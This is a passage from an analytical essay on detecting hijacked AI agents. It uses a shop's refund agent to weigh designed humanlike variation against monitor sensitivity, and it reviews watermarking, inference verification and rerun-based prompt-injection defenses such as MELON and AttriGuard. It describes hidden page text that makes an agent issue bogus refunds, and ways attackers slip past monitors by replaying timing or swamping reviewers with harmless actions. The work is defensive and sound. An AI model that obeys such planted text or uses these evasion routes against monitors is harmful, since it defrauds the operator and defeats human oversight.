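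A monitor can remove added actions in the same way. In the earlier example, a sociable agent emailed someone new in 5% of normal sessions, which reduced the evidence provided by recipients from 2.8 nats to 0.8. If a program chose those sessions and recipients from a seed, the monitor could ignore exactly those emails and recover the full 2.8 nats. This works less well for actions that influence the agent's later steps. If a random extra search leads the agent to a different product page, the later steps still reflect that search after the monitor deletes it from the trace.

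### Watermarks in control engineering

Control engineers add known noise solely to detect intruders. The controller of a chemical plant, for example, reads sensors and adjusts valves. An attacker could record the sensor readings on a normal day and play them back to the controller while tampering with the plant. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019) explain in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* that replayed readings have the same statistics as real ones, so the attack can go undetected in many systems.

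The remedy is a physical watermark, a secret random signal that the controller adds to its commands. For example, the controller might open a valve slightly more or less than necessary. Real readings respond to these small changes, but replayed readings reflect what the controller was doing when they were recorded.

Let y be a reading's deviation from its mean, φ the part of that deviation that the watermark should have caused, U the variance of φ, and W the variance from everything else. The test that Liu and colleagues use raises an alarm when

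g = (y − φ)² / W − y² / (W + U)

exceeds a threshold. The first term is large when the reading doesn't fit the watermark, and the second is large when it doesn't fit a replay either.

The shop's pause can serve as a watermark too. Suppose an attacker has stolen the shop's credentials and issues refunds with a script that copies the timing of old sessions. One refund takes 118 seconds, 28 more than the average of 90. If the seed gives a pause of 49 seconds for that session, 19 more than average, then g is 81/100 − 784/400, or about −1.2, and the refund looks normal. If the seed gives a pause of 8 seconds, 22 less than average, then g is about 23, and the refund looks suspicious.

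The average evidence that each observation gives of a replay is

D = U/W − ½ log(1 + U/W)

The pause has three times the natural variance, so D is about 2.3 nats per refund if the pauses are bell-shaped. With false alarms 370 refunds apart, the first-order delay is about three refunds. Without the seed, the shop could not detect the attacker from the refund times, however long it watched, because the attacker has copied their distribution. This is the clearest case in which added noise improves detection.

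*Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Goyal, Somarakis and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a simpler statistic, the sum of the squared differences between the readings and the controller's predictions, each divided by its normal variance. In the shop's case, a normal refund would add 1 on average and a replayed one would add 7. The increase is twice U/W because the pause that the monitor expects is missing and an old, unrelated pause has replaced it.

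### What a watermark costs

A watermark makes the plant run slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues describe it as extra noise fed into the system and note that more effective watermarks degrade performance more. Engineers therefore decide how much loss they can tolerate and choose the most effective watermark within that limit.

Salimi, Dey and Ahlén (2018), in *Sequential Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Watermarking*, worked out how much detection speed this buys. Their attacker replaces the readings of a single sensor with invented ones. The controller runs a CUSUM on two numbers at each step, the error in its prediction of the reading and the watermark it has just added. The prediction already allows for the watermark, so in normal operation the two numbers are unrelated. Invented readings don't respond to the watermark, so during an attack the error becomes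 correlated with it. The evidence per step is

D = ½ log( 1 / (1 − λ²) ) + ½ (r − 1 − log r)

where λ is the correlation during the attack, and r is the variance of the prediction error during the attack divided by its normal variance. The second term is the formula given earlier for a change in variance. The first term is extra evidence that only a monitor with a copy of the watermark can use.

The table below applies the formulas to one of the paper's examples, with a CUSUM threshold of 4.6 nats. The control cost is a weighted average of how far the system strays from its target and how much the controller intervenes.

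| Watermark variance | Control cost | First-order delay, prediction errors only | First-order delay, errors and watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.38 | 72 | 72 |
| 0.1 | 1.53 | 64 | 54 |
| 1 | 2.92 | 28 | 16 |

The weaker watermark makes detection 25% faster and raises the control cost by 11%. The stronger one cuts the detection delay by more than three quarters but more than doubles the control cost. Even a monitor that ignores the watermark detects the attack sooner, because the controller keeps predicting a response that doesn't occur and its errors grow.

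A watermark shows whether behavior came through the expected channel, so it would expose the script with stolen credentials or someone feeding the monitor old traces. It wouldn't expose an agent hijacked by planted text, because that agent's refunds still pass through the program that adds the pauses. Against this kind of hijack, the shop benefits only from subtracting the pause.

### Recomputing a model's choices

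A monitor can't subtract the randomness in a model's own choices, because that randomness selects words instead of adding to a number. But it can repeat the selection with the same random numbers. Many systems choose the next token by adding noise to each token's score and taking the highest total,

total_i = z_i + T × g_i

where z is the score, T is the temperature and g is a random number from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. This method selects each token with exactly the probability that the temperature formula gives it. Here it is applied to the four actions from Hydari and Iqbal's refund example, at temperature 1 and with invented noise:

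| Action | Score | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Escalate | 1.35 | 1.8 | 3.15 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

The agent escalates. A monitor that has the seed can tell that this is the only correct choice, rather than just something that happens one time in five.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses this to check whether a company that serves a model is running it as promised. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished output through its own copy of the model, recomputes the totals with the shared seed, and measures how far each chosen token falls below the highest total. A correct token scores 0. If the agent in the table had denied the request, the score would have been 3.55. The verifier needs only one pass over the text, which is faster than generating it again.

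The verifier has to average many scores because computers round differently, which occasionally changes the chosen token when two candidates are nearly tied. Karvonen and colleagues found that the verifier and the provider usually agreed on 97–99% of tokens when the verifier used the right seed, even on different hardware. With the wrong seed, they still agreed on 76–85% of tokens, because the model often assigns nearly all the probability to one token.

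The number of tokens needed depends on the fault. These are the AUROCs for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of three models to check, when the verifier had to tolerate differences between types of hardware:

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | Weights cut to 4 bits | Cache cut to 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
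| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

Using fewer bits to store a model's weights (its learned numbers) or its cache (intermediate results for earlier tokens) makes the model cheaper to run but less exact. The small change in temperature was hard to detect in this test, but a few thousand tokens were enough when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider.

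A verifier without the seed can still measure how improbable the tokens are on average. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that detecting faults such as reduced weights this way takes 5 to 10 times as many samples as it does with the seed. A dishonest provider can also defeat this check by adjusting the temperature until the average looks right, which doesn't work against a verifier that has the seed.

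For the shop, such a check would detect a silent model update, which is one kind of sudden drift, but not an agent that had followed planted text. The planted text is part of the recorded input, so the verifier's copy of the model reads it too and produces the same bogus refund, and every token scores close to 0. A corrupted memory would also pass, because in both cases the fault is in what the model has read, not in the model or its sampling.

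The exception is when the model has read something that isn't in the log. Karvonen and colleagues checked five public services that ran the same Llama model and found that two used an older prompt format, which probably explained much of their divergence. If someone added an instruction to the prompt but kept it out of the log, that could also raise the scores.

The check also requires the model's weights and, at any temperature above zero, the sampling seed. A company that rents access to a closed model has neither, but the model's provider could run the check on its own servers.

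### Running the agent again without the request

A monitor can detect planted text by changing what the agent reads and checking whether its actions change. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this by running the agent twice. The second run gets the same tool results, but a neutral prompt replaces the user's request: "Summarize the provided content. If there are any instructions, execute them." If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from the tool results, not the user, so MELON raises an alarm.

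Suppose the shop's agent has opened the product page with the hidden line about refunds. In the second run, the agent doesn't know that a customer wants to return anything, but it reads the hidden line and tries to issue the refund. The tool calls in the two runs match, so MELON stops the agent before the real refund goes out. In a normal session, the agent sees only an order record and a product description in the second run, and it has no reason to call a tool.

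Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The strongest of four attacks succeeded in 51% of cases without a defense and in 0.95% with MELON. The average success rate across all four attacks with MELON was 0.24%. Both MELON rates are calculated over all attempted attacks, including those that would have failed anyway, so they aren't false-negative rates. Dividing 0.95 by 51 suggests that MELON missed roughly 2% of the cases in which the strongest attack would have worked.

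The false-positive rate was 9.3%, or nine of 97 normal tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these cases are real security risks, but a user who wrote the list would call them false alarms.

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) later tested MELON on a larger version of the benchmark with a partly different set of attacks. The average attack success rate on GPT-4o was again low, at 0.95%, but the false-positive rate was 23.7%. If 2% of sessions were hijacked and MELON caught nearly all of them, about 18% of its alarms would be genuine at the earlier test's lower false-positive rate, and about 8% at 23.7%.

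### How variation disturbs the comparison

Natural variability makes it harder to interpret a match or a mismatch between the two runs. MELON treats a match as a sign of hijacking, so random differences make it miss hijacks. Zhu and colleagues set the temperature to zero to avoid this. They also designed MELON to ignore irrelevant differences by comparing tool calls but not the accompanying text, and email recipients but not contents. When it compared the full responses instead, the strongest attack succeeded in 17% of cases, up from 0.95%.

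The two runs can also reach the same action at different times. The second run has no request to deal with, so it tends to obey the planted text sooner. MELON therefore stores every call from the second run and compares each new call in the first run with the whole list. Without the list, attack success rose from 0.95% to 1.75%.

Of 66 attacks that got past MELON on three models, 48 achieved their goal through text alone, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. In the other 18, the two runs still made different tool calls. Sometimes the first run already had information that the second run fetched again, and sometimes the agent invented a fact or a tool. Since the temperature was zero, the change in prompt probably caused most of these differences.

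Random differences have the opposite effect on a detector that looks for mismatches. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the user's request in the second run and rewrites the tool results so that they inform the agent without commanding it. For example, a command to send a report becomes a statement that the text contains a request to send one. If a tool call disappears in the second run, AttriGuard attributes the call to the tool results and blocks it. A normal call that disappears by chance therefore causes a false alarm.

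### Whether the same seed helps

Using the same noise in both runs should remove some of these chance differences. Suppose that issuing a refund is a single random choice. A customer's request makes a refund 90% likely, and without the request it is 10% likely. Planted text makes it 90% likely either way. Once the first run has issued a refund, these are the chances that MELON's second run does the same:

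| Session | Separate noise | Same noise |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked (correct alarm) | 90% | 100% |
| Normal (false alarm) | 10% | 11% |

With the same noise, MELON catches every hijack in this example and raises barely any more false alarms. AttriGuard would benefit too. If a normal refund is still 90% likely after its rewriting and a hijacked one is 10% likely, using the same noise would cut its false alarms from 10% to zero and raise its misses from 10% to 11%.

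The improvement comes from a property that *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) calls counterfactual stability. If two runs share their Gumbel noise, a changed prompt can replace a token only with one whose probability has risen relative to the original token's. *Cord* (2026) proves more generally that sharing the noise never increases the variance of the difference between two runs whose other random inputs are independent. Sharing has no effect at temperature zero, because there is no noise to share.

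Researchers already use shared noise to make other comparisons fairer. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) gives two models the same noise before comparing their answers. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) reuses the noise behind a piece of student writing but changes the target score in the prompt, to get a better or worse version that is otherwise similar.

But a real agent may write hundreds of tokens before it calls a tool, and a single early difference can undo the benefit of shared noise. Even if shared noise cut the chance of a difference to 1% per token, only 37% of pairs would still be identical after 100 tokens, and fewer than 1% after 500. After the first difference, the two runs are continuing different texts. If the second run has an extra word, the noise that selected the tool's name in the first run is used to select a different word in the second.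 The runs may then be hardly more alike than if each had its own noise.

Runs can diverge early. Bjarnason and colleagues found that coding agents' runs typically diverged at token 56, even at temperature zero. A shared seed would probably help MELON very little, because its second run has a different task and may diverge at the first word. It should help AttriGuard more, since both of its runs answer the same customer. Nobody seems to have tested a shared seed with either method.

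Both of the newer detectors limit the effect of variation by starting the runs they compare from the same point at each step. According to He and colleagues, if the second run continues freely, small differences in planning build up and cause false alarms. AttriGuard therefore gives the second run an exact copy of the agent's earlier actions and asks only for the next one. AgentSentry restores the agent's saved state after each tool result, changes what the agent reads and keeps the sampling settings fixed. With either detector, the runs can still diverge within a step.

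AttriGuard also tolerates harmless differences in arguments. If both runs call the same tool with different arguments, a language model judges whether the call still serves the user's request. False alarms also arose when an agent made two independent calls at once in the first run but one at a time in the second. He and colleagues reduced these false alarms by telling the agent always to make independent calls together.

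The reported error rates for these methods depend heavily on who ran the test. In tests by He and colleagues, no standard attack succeeded against AttriGuard, and the agent completed only about 3% fewer normal tasks. When Zhang and colleagues tested AttriGuard on GPT-4o, 4% of attacks succeeded and AttriGuard interfered with 26% of normal tasks. The tests by He and colleagues excluded tasks in which the user hands control to outside content, but these were only four of 96, too few to explain most of the gap. Zhang and colleagues report no successful attacks against their own system, AgentSentry, and false-positive rates of 2–5%.

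Humanlike actions would complicate reruns further. If a separate program inserts random lookups into the agent's work, the second run won't reproduce them, and a detector that looks for mismatches would flag each one. The shop can avoid this by recording which calls the program inserted and leaving them out of the comparison. If the designer instead tells the model to vary its steps, there is no such record, and the monitor has to rely on restoring states and allowing some mismatches.

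## How can usability be weighed against detection?

When a monitor can neither ignore added variation nor subtract it, the shop misses more hijacks, does more reviews, or both. It can estimate what these cost in money and compare the total with what the variation is worth to customers.

Suppose the agent handles 10,000 sessions a day and attackers hijack ten of them. The monitor uses refund times, and hijacked refunds are on average three natural standard deviations faster than normal ones. The designer then adds random pauses with the same variance as the natural variation. If both kinds of variation are bell-shaped, the shop's two simplest responses give these results:

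| | Hijacks missed a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added variation | 2.5 | 100 | 7% |
| Added variation, same false-positive rate | 5.8 | 100 | 4% |
| Added variation, same miss rate | 2.5 | 740 | 1% |

To catch as many hijacks as before, the shop has to let the false-positive rate rise from 1% to 7.4%. A pause equally likely to be any length from zero to 35 seconds has the variance assumed here, but the shape of its distribution makes it slightly less harmful to detection. With such pauses, the second row would show about 5.4 missed hijacks.

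### The price of misses and reviews

According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, a false positive takes a security analyst a few minutes to review. If a review takes four minutes and the reviewer earns $30 an hour, each review costs $2. Each day, the shop can either accept 3.3 more missed hijacks or pay about $1,280 for 640 more reviews. The reviews are cheaper if a missed hijack costs more than about $390.

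The shop can also choose a threshold between these two, or outside them, to make the total cost as low as possible. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives a formula for the expected cost per case. For n sessions a day it becomes

daily cost = n × [ (1 − π) × f × c + π × m × L ]

where π is the share of sessions that are hijacked, f the false-positive rate, m the false-negative rate, c the cost of a false alert and L the loss from a missed hijack. The cheapest rule is to raise an alarm whenever the probability of a hijack exceeds c / (c + L). With c = $2 and L = $400, that is about 0.5%.

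The table shows results at the lowest-cost threshold for each of three loss sizes. In each pair, the first number is without the added variation and the second is with it.

| Loss per missed hijack | Hijacks missed a day | False alerts a day | Daily cost | Extra cost per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 4.2 / 7.8 | 25 / 18 | $220 / $350 | 1.3 cents |
| $400 | 1.7 / 3.8 | 209 / 344 | $1,090 / $2,210 | 11 cents |
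| $4,000 | 0.4 / 0.8 | 1,022 / 2,314 | $3,710 / $7,930 | 42 cents |

These costs leave out reviews of real hijacks, which add at most $20 a day.

When a missed hijack costs only $40, the best response to the variation is to raise fewer alerts and let more hijacks through. At the original 1% false-positive rate, reviewing every alert costs about $215 a day without the variation and prevents $300 in losses. With the variation, reviewing every alert costs $208 and prevents only $168, so the shop would lose money.

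*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) found a similar reversal in an environmental application. When the penalty for a miss was 5 units, a system that sent doubtful cases to a person had a slightly higher average loss than full automation (0.275 against 0.268 per case). Its loss was 19% lower than full automation's when the penalty was 10 units and 78% lower when it was 100.

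With a $400 loss, halving the cost of a review to $1 lowers the extra cost of the variation by only about a fifth, from about $1,130 a day to $920. The shop can afford more reviews, but it still misses more hijacks than it would without the variation.

### What the variation has to be worth

The last column of the table is the smallest benefit per session that would justify the pauses. If keeping a customer is worth $50 and each session involves a different customer, the pauses have to keep one extra customer in every 3,800 sessions to be justified when a missed hijack costs $40, one in every 440 when it costs $400, and one in every 120 when it costs $4,000.

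The shop could test this, but the test would be slow. If half of its customers normally come back, one extra returning customer in 440 is a rise of 0.23 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise between two groups of customers, the shop would need about 1.5 million sessions, or five months of its traffic.

The test should compare random pauses with constant ones, which don't weaken detection. No user study has shown that uneven timing itself benefits users, so the shop has little reason to pay even 1.3 cents a session for it. Varied wording has better support, from the exercise-coach experiment, and it doesn't weaken detection by a monitor that reads tool calls.

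### When reviewers can't keep up

The calculation assumes that the shop can buy as many reviews as it wants without their quality falling. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) observes that, in practice, operators set the false-positive rate according to how much they can review. A shop with one reviewer can handle about 100 alerts a day, so it will have the 5.8 misses no matter how much a miss costs.

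Sending that reviewer more actions could let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is reliable up to a set capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each additional review, down to a minimum of 20%. The test used 125 actions by coding agents, and a language model decided which ones to send to the reviewer. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer received every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer received only 64% of actions.

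Under the same reviewer model, the shop would catch fewer hijacks with the lower threshold unless it added reviewers. Suppose one person is fully reliable for 100 alerts a day. With the lower threshold, the monitor raises about 745 alerts, including 7.5 real hijacks, but the tired reviewer recognizes only 2.5 of them. With the original threshold, the monitor flags 4.2 hijacks and the reviewer recognizes nearly all of them. The shop would need about seven reviewers to get the benefit of the lower threshold.

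Turan assumed the rate of reviewer fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so the exact figures mean little. But the simulation also suggests that attackers could exploit humanlike actions. When 88% of routine actions went to the reviewer, an attacker who hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones succeeded 40% of the time. An agent that adds unusual but harmless actions would tire its reviewers even without an attacker's help.

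Even a fresh reviewer makes mistakes. According to *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a review pays only if the probability of an error is greater than r + c / L, where r is the probability that an error remains after the review. With a $400 loss and a perfect reviewer, the shop should review any session with more than a 0.5% chance of being a hijack. If r is 1%, the threshold rises to 1.5%, and many of the weaker alerts aren't worth reviewing. In the environmental study, sending cases to a reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%.

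### Comparing the design choices

A designer can avoid much of this loss. The figures below are for a 1% false-positive rate, assuming each monitored feature separates hijacked from normal sessions as well as refund time does.

| Design choice | Hijacks missed a day | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Vary wording and timing, never actions | 2.5 using tool calls, 5.8 using timing | Variety in how the agent works |
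| Record tool calls before adding variation | 2.5 | A single record of what the customer saw |
| Log the random choices | 2.5 | Simplicity, since the shop must protect the log |
| Keep the range fixed and documented | 5.8 | Freedom to adjust the variation |
| Add no variation to refunds | 2.5 | A consistent manner |
| Rely on permissions and fixed rules | Depends on the rules | Some legitimate exceptions |

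**Agents should vary their wording and timing, but never their actions.** Keeping actions consistent gives up little, because no user study has measured a benefit from varied tool calls. Varying actions can also leave a monitor with no usable threshold. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out that if some share of normal sessions gets a monitor's highest score, the false-positive rate can't go below that share unless the monitor flags nothing. If a skipped parcel check gets the highest score and the agent skips 2% of checks, as in the earlier example, the shop gets about 200 alerts a day. If it can review only 100 a day, it has to ignore about half of the alerts at random, including about half of the hijacks among them.

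The shop should record tool calls before variation is added, which is possible only if a separate program adds it. The shop also needs a record of the final messages to settle disputes with customers.

**Logging the random choices** lets a monitor subtract the logged pauses, which restores the original detection rate, but anyone who obtains the log in advance can imitate the agent's timing. Many companies would first need better logs of their agents' other actions. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that only 49% of organizations can audit every action their agents take.

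**A fixed, documented range** keeps the baseline valid, although it recovers none of the lost evidence. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for a baseline. If the designer changed the range of pauses every month, the shop would spend half the time or more collecting a new baseline. Documentation also gives the shop a rule that doesn't depend on the baseline. If the longest permitted pause is 35 seconds, a 50-second pause is a fault.

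**Less variation is better where actions are costly or irreversible.** Suppose 1,000 of the day's sessions involve refunds and all ten hijacks are among them. Removing the pauses from those sessions brings the misses back to 2.5, and customers in the other 9,000 still get the humanlike timing. If the shop wants some variation in refunds, pauses of up to 17 seconds have a quarter of the natural variance and raise the misses only to about 3.6.

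The shop can gain even more by focusing its reviewers on refunds. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) suggests that operators can set separate false-alarm budgets for different kinds of tasks. If the shop spends all 100 false alerts on refunds, it misses 0.4 hijacks a day without added variation and 2.0 with it, still fewer than the 2.5 it missed before the designer added any. With a $400 loss and the cheapest threshold, the variation then costs about $420 a day instead of $1,130. An attacker who noticed could switch from refunds to stealing customer data by email, so the shop would need to keep some reviews for other sessions.

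The shop could require a person's approval for the largest refunds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows that the right amount of approval depends on how the expected harm from an unreviewed action compares with the cost of reviewing it. If errors don't spread, the operator should review every action when the expected harm exceeds the cost of review, and none when it is lower. One in 100 refunds in the example is a hijack, so without a monitor, the shop should have a person approve every refund if a hijack costs more than $200. If errors spread from one action to the next, reviewing some actions can be worthwhile even when the harm from each is less than the cost of a review.

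The shop could rely on permissions and fixed rules. Its payment system could block any refund until the warehouse has confirmed the parcel, and send money only to the original card. Neither rule needs a baseline, so variation can't weaken them. If such rules made eight of the ten daily hijacks impossible, the added pauses would cause about 0.7 extra misses a day instead of 3.3.

These rules would also block a customer whose parcel the courier lost, so an employee would have to handle those cases. The rules wouldn't stop an attacker who follows them, for example by getting the agent to refund a returned parcel that contains the wrong item. The experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) saw a similar division of labor in cybersecurity. Human-written signatures of known threats have generally worked better than automatic anomaly detection. But one interviewee considered anomaly detection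 the best available approach to threats nobody has seen before.

AWS recommends authorizing each of an agent's requests separately. It also warns against giving one component access to sensitive data, contact with the outside world and exposure to untrusted content at once. The shop's agent has all three, so the shop could split it into one agent that reads web pages and another that issues refunds. In December 2026, AWS introduced Greenlight, a service meant to keep agents within their limits, according to Netzwoche's *AWS lanciert Tools für vertrauenswürdige KI-Agenten* (2026).

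I would start by limiting the agent's permissions, because this reduces the number of hijacks a monitor has to find, and then add any variation after the tool calls are logged. Customers would get the same varied replies, and the monitor would keep almost all of its evidence.

### Current guidance and products

AWS and Google both publish detailed guidance on monitoring agents for unusual behavior, but neither company's guidance covers variation that a designer adds on purpose.

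The AWS guidance on baselines recommends tracking how often an agent chooses each tool, how many reasoning steps it takes and how often it passes a case to a person. It advises updating the baseline weekly for agents that are still changing and monthly or less often for stable ones. To prevent alert fatigue, in which teams start ignoring alerts, it recommends sending performance anomalies to automated investigation, behavioral anomalies to human review and security anomalies to immediate escalation. Response time is classed as a performance measure, so random pauses would mostly add to the automated investigations, while random actions would add to the human reviews.

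A second page, AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, suggests that a customer-support agent's monitor might track outgoing email and retrievals of other customers' data. Random pauses wouldn't affect either measure, but a more sociable agent would send more email. The page also says that automatic baselines adapt to "normal variation patterns". They would presumably adapt to designed variation too, so the only harm to detection would be missed hijacks, which the shop might never discover.

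The same page recommends automatically revoking an agent's credentials when an anomaly is severe enough. This makes a false alarm much more disruptive than a four-minute review. At a 1% false-positive rate, the shop's agent would lose its credentials about every 14 minutes. If the shop could tolerate one false shutdown a week, the refund-time monitor would catch 1.2 of the ten daily hijacks without added variation and 0.2 with it. Added variation therefore reduces detection proportionally more under automatic shutdowns than under human review.

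Google's Agent Anomaly Detection has been in private preview since September 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, simple statistical models first pick out unusual sessions, a language model then examines them, and a third layer analyzes individual tool calls. The analysis runs separately from the agent, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but the agent may issue a bogus refund before the alert arrives.

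This design could reduce the cost of reviewing the extra alerts that added variation causes. If each check by the language model cost 5 cents, 640 extra alerts from the first layer would cost $32 a day instead of $1,280. The saving depends on how often the model dismisses a real hijack, and Google Cloud gives no error rates. The first layer may also miss a hijack that blends into the normal variation, in which case the model would never check it.

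Extra actions could still cause problems for the first layer. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, describes an inventory agent that calls one tool repeatedly to retrieve a whole catalog. The agent breaks no explicit rule, but its behavior can count as unusual. An agent that made needless lookups to seem human could look much the same. Google also plans to let customers write their own detectors, including fixed rules, and test them on past traffic. The shop could use these tests to compare how many normal sessions a rule would flag before and after the designer added variation.

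Many companies have trouble with baselines even without designed variation. *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026) reports on a November 2026 survey by Abnormal AI, a security company that sells behavioral monitoring, in which 46% of security professionals said they couldn't establish safe baselines for agents. According to *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), about two in five rated their organizations very or extremely effective at establishing them. Roughly half kept baselines for agents, compared with 76% for user sign-ins. Abnormal AI has a commercial interest in these findings, and the published accounts don't mention designed variability.

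Pogorelec also reports that investigating unusual activity can take hours, so the shop's figure of $2 per review may be too low. If each review took an hour and cost $30, extra reviews would cost less than extra misses only if a missed hijack cost more than about $5,800.

A miss could also lose the shop far more than one $40 refund if an attacker had planted a false refund policy in the agent's memory. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 600 security chiefs by Trellix, another security vendor, in which detection and response took an average of 15 hours. The shop's agent handles about 6,250 sessions in that time.
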